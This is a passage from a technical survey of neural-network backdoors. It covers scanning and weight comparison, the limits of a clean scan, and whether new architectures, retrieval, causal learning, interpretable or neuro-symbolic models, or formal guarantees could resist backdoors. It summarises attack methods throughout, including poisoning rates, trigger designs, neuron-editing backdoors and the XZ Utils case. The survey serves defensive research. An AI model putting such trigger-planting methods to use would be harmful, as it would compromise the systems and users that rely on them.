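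The 90% figure overstates how useful these triggers would be to an attacker. The search computes a new change for every image and needs access to the network, whereas a planted sticker works on many images without further computation. Ordinary adversarial attacks, which ignore $d$, succeeded about as often. Many honestly trained networks are also vulnerable to such attacks, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. The ordinary attacks often moved the activations in the backdoor's direction too, which is better evidence that it did.

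Some evidence from language models suggests that a backdoor can respond to triggers other than the one planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) replaced the trigger words of several planted backdoors with different ones and found that these could also produce harmful answers. This helps scanning, because a scanner has to find only one working trigger, but it makes repair harder, because training the model to ignore that trigger may leave others working.

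### Comparing a model with its original weights

Some backdoors involve no training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely used neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that an edited model behaved normally in standard safety tests. In one demonstration, a change of date led an AI agent to download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

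Advanced AI agents could spot unusual weights when the researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required comparing them with the original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while edits like these make large changes to a few groups of weights, so the edits stand out when a defender subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. TrojAI's weight analysis was also best suited to fine-tuned models, because a detector could compare them with the clean model they came from.

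Comparing a model with the developer's original protects against later tampering, whether in storage or in a company's own systems. It doesn't protect against a developer who planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the original then contains the backdoor too. It is also less conclusive when a supplier has fine-tuned the model, because poisoned fine-tuning can change weights as broadly as honest fine-tuning does.

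### What a clean scan shows

A clean result lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner has caught in tests. Suppose one in 100 models in a repository has a backdoor like those in Microsoft's main experiment, and the scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms. About one in 800 of the models that pass would still have such a backdoor. If one in 100 models instead had a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, the risk among models that pass would still be one in 100.

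The defender rarely knows which of these cases applies. Some attackers design their backdoors to defeat known scanners, so scanners may catch fewer new backdoors than their detection rates on older attacks suggest. The theorems on undetectable backdoors also rule out a universal scanner for some kinds of network. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

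A scanner also needs some idea of what counts as bad behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that a language model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is not something anyone wants to remove. The post concludes that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. This claim is too strong for backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, because BAIT and Microsoft's scanner can find such replies without knowing them in advance. The claim is more convincing for behaviour such as writing insecure code, where the scanner needed a separate test for security flaws.

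A positive result is easier to check, at least when the scanner returns a trigger, because the defender can add that trigger to new prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. However, a working trigger may be a natural backdoor that nobody planted. Weight analysis gives only a score, so a model it flags needs further investigation.

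## What a different architecture would have to change

Scanning and repair work on the network as it is. A different kind of learning system might stop backdoors from forming or make them easy to see, but only if it removed one of their causes.

To resist backdoors, a new design would have to address at least one of their four main causes. Neural networks have room for extra rules that clean data never contradict, and a few hundred examples can be enough to teach them one. A new design could leave less room for arbitrary rules or give small groups of examples less influence. Nobody can reliably read such a rule from the finished weights, so a third option is to make the link between input and output readable by people. Most tasks also lack a specification, meaning a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable, so a defender can only compare a strange answer with more examples. The fourth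 option is to provide a specification. No design has yet achieved any of these changes in a model as capable as today's large language models.

### Other neural networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. A state-space model reads the patches in sequence and carries a running summary from one to the next. But training adjusts the weights of both these models and spiking networks to fit labelled examples, so pairing a trigger with a label works for the same reason as in *BadNets*.

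Vision transformers are vulnerable. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports attack success rates above 99% when the attacker knows the model, and typically above 90% otherwise. The fraction of data that must be poisoned can differ between designs. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* found that poisoning 1% of the data with a simple patch failed on two small vision transformers, so it raised the fraction to 10%. But *IU* (2026) reached a 75.4% success rate on a vision transformer with only 0.62% of the data poisoned, using a trigger designed on a convolutional network.

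Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, came close to isolating the effect of the state-space component by comparing Vim, a state-space model, with MambaOut, a convolutional network made of similar blocks without that component. After fine-tuning on ImageNet with 2% of the images poisoned, a small patch in the corner triggered the backdoor 99.2% of the time in Vim and 35.3% in MambaOut. MambaOut had made ten passes over the data and Vim only three, so a lack of training does not explain MambaOut's lower rate. When the trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image, the rates were closer, at 86.4% for Vim and 73.3% for MambaOut.

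Leaving out a component therefore weakened one kind of trigger a good deal and another only slightly. Attackers can also adapt their triggers. Randomly deleting a fifth of the image patches cut the success rate of the corner-patch trigger on Vim to 38.8%, but a trigger that Lee and colleagues designed to repeat one pixel in every patch still worked 94.1% of the time.

A new design can give the attacker new places to put a trigger. Spiking networks often process recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness over time. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) used triggers that changed the playback speed, delayed the recording or swapped some of its frames, without adding anything to the picture. These worked nearly 100% of the time on three datasets, with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. *BadScan* (2024) built a backdoor into the architecture of a state-space model, where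 retraining the weights does not remove it.

Defences also tend to lag behind new architectures. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, most methods target convolutional networks, and many reduce clean accuracy much more in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. Someone who switches to a newer architecture may lose the benefit of existing scanners while remaining vulnerable to backdoors.

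### Smaller models, frozen features and retrieval

Limiting what training can change makes planting a backdoor harder, as the results on frozen features and low-rank fine-tuning showed. But freezing features also reduces accuracy, and even a linear classifier can learn to respond to a trigger.

Frozen random features also help a different attacker, the dishonest trainer, who can hide a secret in random numbers that training never changes. This is why most of the white-box proofs of undetectable tampering concern networks of this kind. A design that makes poisoning harder can therefore make tampering by the trainer harder to detect.

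Partition-and-vote training reduces the influence of a few examples directly, but it also costs accuracy.

A retrieval system keeps much of its knowledge in a store of documents, which it searches when a question arrives. Developers could therefore train the model itself on a smaller, carefully checked dataset, but an attacker can plant a document in the store instead of a training example. The document takes effect as soon as the system adds it, and the system retrieves it only for questions that match it, so the wording of a question can act as the trigger.

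Retrieval makes repair easier. An operator can record which documents the system retrieved for a bad answer and delete the one responsible, which is simpler than removing a training example's effect from a network's weights. But the model that reads the documents is still a trained network. If it has a backdoor, an attacker can put the trigger in a public document and wait for someone else to ask a question that retrieves it.

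### Would a causal learner ignore the trigger?

A learner that used only the causes of the correct label would ignore a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker doesn't turn it into a speed limit sign. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a way to look for such causes by training on several environments, such as photographs from different places. Cows often appear on green backgrounds, but how often varies by place. The learner should keep only features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, so it should discard the background and keep the cow's shape.

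Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse when this can work. In their main example, the label $Y$ depends on the genuine features in the same way everywhere, while the misleading features in environment $e$ follow the label:

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\,Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

Here $\mu^{(e)}$ is the strength of the link in that environment and $\eta^{(e)}$ is random noise. If $\mu^{(e)}$ varies, the learner may detect that the link is unstable. They prove that if $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the genuine features, because both kinds of feature have an equally stable relation to the label.

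A trigger that an attacker spreads evenly across every environment fits this description. An attacker who publishes poisoned pages on the open web might do this by accident if the developer's "environments" are just different parts of one web crawl.

Poisoning a single environment may be enough. Suppose the photographs from France are clean, while those from Germany include stop signs with yellow stickers and the label "speed limit". One possible rule classifies signs by shape, except that it labels any sign with a yellow sticker "speed limit". This rule makes no mistakes in either country, because no French photograph shows the sticker, so nothing in the data shows that the rule is unstable. The equation above avoids this problem only because the noise makes the misleading feature vary in every environment.

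The French data could rule out the backdoor only if it included correctly labelled signs with stickers. Manoj and Blum's theorem implies the same condition, that clean data must vary in the direction of the trigger. Causal learning gives the developer a reason to collect such data but doesn't remove the need for it.

The number of environments needed is another obstacle. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), if there are no more environments than dimensions of misleading features, a linear predictor that uses only misleading features can do better in training than the causal predictor. Zhou and colleagues prove that one condition is sufficient for success, but it requires more environments than misleading dimensions. For inputs with 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them genuine, this condition requires at least 9,901 environments. They also construct problems in which the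 data are sufficient to identify the genuine features but, under a further assumption, no fast algorithm can find them.

Varying the training environments helped in experiments on handwritten digits whose colours gave a misleading clue to the label. Models trained with invariant risk minimisation classified 61% of the worst-affected group correctly when the colour clue was equally strong in every environment, and 84% when its strength varied widely. Accuracy with ordinary training also rose, from 54% to 76%, so most of the gain came from the more varied data.

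*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, notes that few researchers have applied these ideas to planted triggers. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) applies them to text models. In *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) train one image model to learn the backdoor, then train a second whose internal representations share as little information as possible with the first model's. This reduced the threat from six attacks and kept accuracy high.

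The method needs no separate environments, but it depends on the first model learning the trigger and not much else, which assumes that networks learn triggers faster than other features. A natural-looking trigger such as a hat would be harder for the method to handle, because a network might learn it no faster than a cat's ears.

### Models that people can read

Even ordinary weights sometimes reveal a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token from the weights of fine-tuned language models, without running the models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The two models had only about 360 million parameters each, and attackers who knew the method could defeat it by adjusting the size of the weights. A design that forced the network to stay readable might leave attackers less freedom to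 hide a trigger.

A concept bottleneck model first converts an image into concepts with human names, such as a bird's beak length and wing colour, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. People can see which concepts led to an answer, but that alone does not keep triggers out. In *CAT* (2024), the trigger is a combination of concepts. The attack picks concepts that matter little for the correct answer, and clean accuracy stays high. A reviewer reading the list of concepts sees a short beak and a particular wing colour, which look much less suspicious than a visible trigger such as a yellow sticker. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence for such models.

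In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each update, kept only the largest weights in every matrix. The sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person has a realistic chance of tracing them.

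To find the part of a model that performs a task, the researchers switched off as many components as they could while keeping the model able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

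Reading another circuit exposed a weakness that nobody had planted. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and the same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This is close to what a defender wants, because the researchers used the mechanism to work out which inputs would make the model fail.

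The researchers had chosen the task in advance, however, which a defender looking for an unknown trigger cannot do. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could trace it without examples of the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217, so they expect tracing this circuit without examples to be difficult.

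Sparse weights don't rule out a backdoor either. If nine connections can match quotation marks, a rule linking one phrase to one reply might not need many more. Such a rule might be easier to spot in a sparse model, though. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. But nobody seems to have planted a backdoor in a weight-sparse transformer to test whether people can find it.

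Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this method to produce models at the frontier of AI.

A cheaper compromise is to make only the fine-tuning readable. The adapter in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* changes a weight matrix's output by

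$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the thin matrices of low-rank adaptation, $r$ is the number of units in the adapter and $\alpha$ scales the change. Each row of $A$ describes a condition on the input, and the matching column of $B$ describes what to add to the output when that condition holds. For each token, only the $k$ units that respond most strongly stay active, such as 8 of 64 in the version for one Google model.

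The researchers fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on data in which 4.8% of the examples carried a trigger. They looked for a set of units that could produce the backdoor on its own and whose removal stopped it. Switching off this set stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. When the adapter covered several layers, the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as one that had never been poisoned. In ordinary adapters, the corresponding sets made up at least half of the adapter.

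This repair is much cleaner than those in TrojAI, but the search compares prompts with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know the trigger. The underlying model also remains unreadable, and a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in that model rather than in the adapter.

### Adding logic to a network

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network recognises things in the input, such as a handwritten digit, and a human-written program calculates the answer from them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of backdoors in such a system. It compares DeepProbLog, a popular framework, with ordinary networks that had the same image-processing part, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

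In one task, the system had to multiply a digit shown in a picture by a second digit given as a number. The attacker could alter the picture and the label, but not the second digit or the rules of arithmetic. A trigger that makes the network read any picture as 0 always produces the answer 0. A trigger that makes it read the picture as 8 produces 24 only when the second digit is 3. No trigger can produce 13, because no two digits have that product.

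Corallo and colleagues call the best success rate that the rules allow the reachability of a target answer $y_t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(y_t) = \max_{z}\ \Pr_{c}\big[\mathcal{K}(z, c) = y_t\big],$$

where $z$ is what the network recognises in the picture, $c$ is the part of the input that the attacker cannot change, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the program. The defender can calculate it before training anything. The table compares it with the measured success of a small patch, averaged over five runs.

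| Task and attacker's target | Reachability | Attack success, ordinary network | Attack success, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 10.5% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 10.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Matching clothes, ankle boot | 56.6% | 99.9% | 56.7% |
| Driving, "forward" | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
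| Driving, "forward" and "stop" together | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The ordinary network's lower figures for multiplication come from one or two runs in which the attack failed completely. For logic, the measured rates closely follow reachability.

The rules did not stop the network from learning the trigger. When 1% of the data was poisoned, triggered images already formed their own cluster inside the network, earlier than in an ordinary network. The rules only limited what the attacker could achieve by making the network misread an image. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the patch succeeded 92.6% of the time on the addition task, compared with 98.4% without the rules.

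Much of the protection in arithmetic came from the second digit, which the attacker could not change. In the driving task, the picture was the system's only input. The rules blocked the contradictory command to drive forward and stop at the same time, but a real attacker is unlikely to choose that command. The rules normally allow driving forward, which is dangerous only when there is an obstacle that the network has failed to report. To catch that failure, the rules would need a source of information that the same trigger cannot corrupt, such as a separate distance sensor.

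### Hidden triggers in ordinary software

One could go further and do without learning. A program written by hand has no training data to poison, its source code is readable, and its designers can say what it should do. Decision trees share some of these advantages, and there is an efficient way to defend them against certain backdoors. But nobody knows how to write rules that recognise a stop sign from pixels as well as a trained network does, and ordinary software can have hidden triggers too.

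Ken Thompson described the classic case of a hidden backdoor in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that only he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. After that, the source code of both programs looked clean, but every new copy of the compiler still contained the backdoor.

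A similar attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, nearly succeeded in 2024. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then released two versions with a backdoor. The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a script included only in the release packages extracted it. On some systems, the code changed the program that handles remote logins so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine.

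The trigger for the XZ Utils backdoor was a message signed with the attacker's private key, so ordinary testing could not have produced it. The black-box backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* relies on digital signatures in the same way. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ Utils attack because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

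These cases show that hidden triggers do not depend on statistical learning. They also show that people can examine readable software once they become suspicious. Investigators could take the XZ code apart, work out what activated it and return to an earlier version. A defender against Thompson's attack can compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. This works because the source code determines exactly what the compiler should do.

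A trained network has no equivalent of source code. The closest thing is a full record of its training, but if the training data was poisoned, repeating the training from that record reproduces the backdoor. An attacker who poisons the data never has to touch the program, unlike one who plants a backdoor in ordinary software.

### What a formal guarantee would have to specify

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of proposals for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

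Proving that a model's output is correct can make a hidden trigger irrelevant. Suppose a language model writes a mathematical proof and a separate program checks every step. If the checker is sound, no trigger can make the checker accept a false theorem, so the user can trust an accepted proof without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. An attacker could still make the model fail to find a proof, or make it prove a slightly different statement if the user lets it write the statement too. The checker and the compiler used to build it also have to be trustworthy, which brings back Thompson's problem on a much smaller scale.

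Most tasks lack such a test. To verify that a car stops at every stop sign, someone would have to define a stop sign in pixels, and people train networks because they cannot write that definition. A narrower specification could list changes to the input that must never alter the answer, as Manoj and Blum's learner does. But the theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that, for some networks, an auditor cannot efficiently prove from the finished model alone that it meets such a specification.

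Agents that act through software may be easier to restrict. A rule requiring a person's signature for payments above a certain amount applies whatever made the agent attempt the payment. The world model must still include every relevant effect of an action, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends overestimating effects where possible. If the model omits a way to split one large payment into many small ones, the proof remains valid, but the agent can still send the full amount without a signature.

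The definition also allows the guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of an absolute proof. If that probability is calculated over ordinary inputs, a low limit does little to rule out backdoors. A model could violate the specification on every input with the trigger and still meet a limit of one in a million, as long as the trigger appears in fewer than one in a million ordinary inputs. To cover backdoors, the world model would have to include an attacker who chooses the input.

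The table summarises which cause each proposal addresses, even if only in part.

| Proposal | Cause it reduces | Main cost | Evidence on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, state-space models, spiking networks | None | Existing defences may work less well | Attack success above 99%, or close to it, on each type |
| Frozen features or low-rank fine-tuning | Room for extra rules | Lower accuracy on some tasks | Attacks need stronger triggers or succeed less often |
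| Partition-and-vote training | Influence of a few examples | Lower accuracy and many models to run | Proof up to a certified number of poisoned examples |
| Retrieval | None, but makes some repairs easier | Checking the stored documents | Documents offer another way in |
| Causal or invariant learning | Room for extra rules, if clean data contradict the trigger | Many varied environments | Zhou and colleagues prove that it fails when the misleading link is the same everywhere |
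| Concept bottlenecks | Unreadable rules | People must define and label concepts | *CAT* plants triggers made of concepts |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Unreadable rules | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power | No known test |
| Readable fine-tuning | Unreadable rules in the adapter | The underlying model stays unreadable | Removes at least 99.9% of a known backdoor's effect |
| Neuro-symbolic systems | Missing specification | People must write the rules | Corallo and colleagues measured 0% for impossible answers and up to 99.9% for allowed ones |
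| Hand-written programs | Influence of training examples, unreadable rules | Poor at tasks such as recognising images | Thompson's compiler and XZ Utils had hidden triggers |
| Formal guarantees | Missing specification | A complete specification, a world model and a trusted verifier | Strong in principle where a program can check the output |
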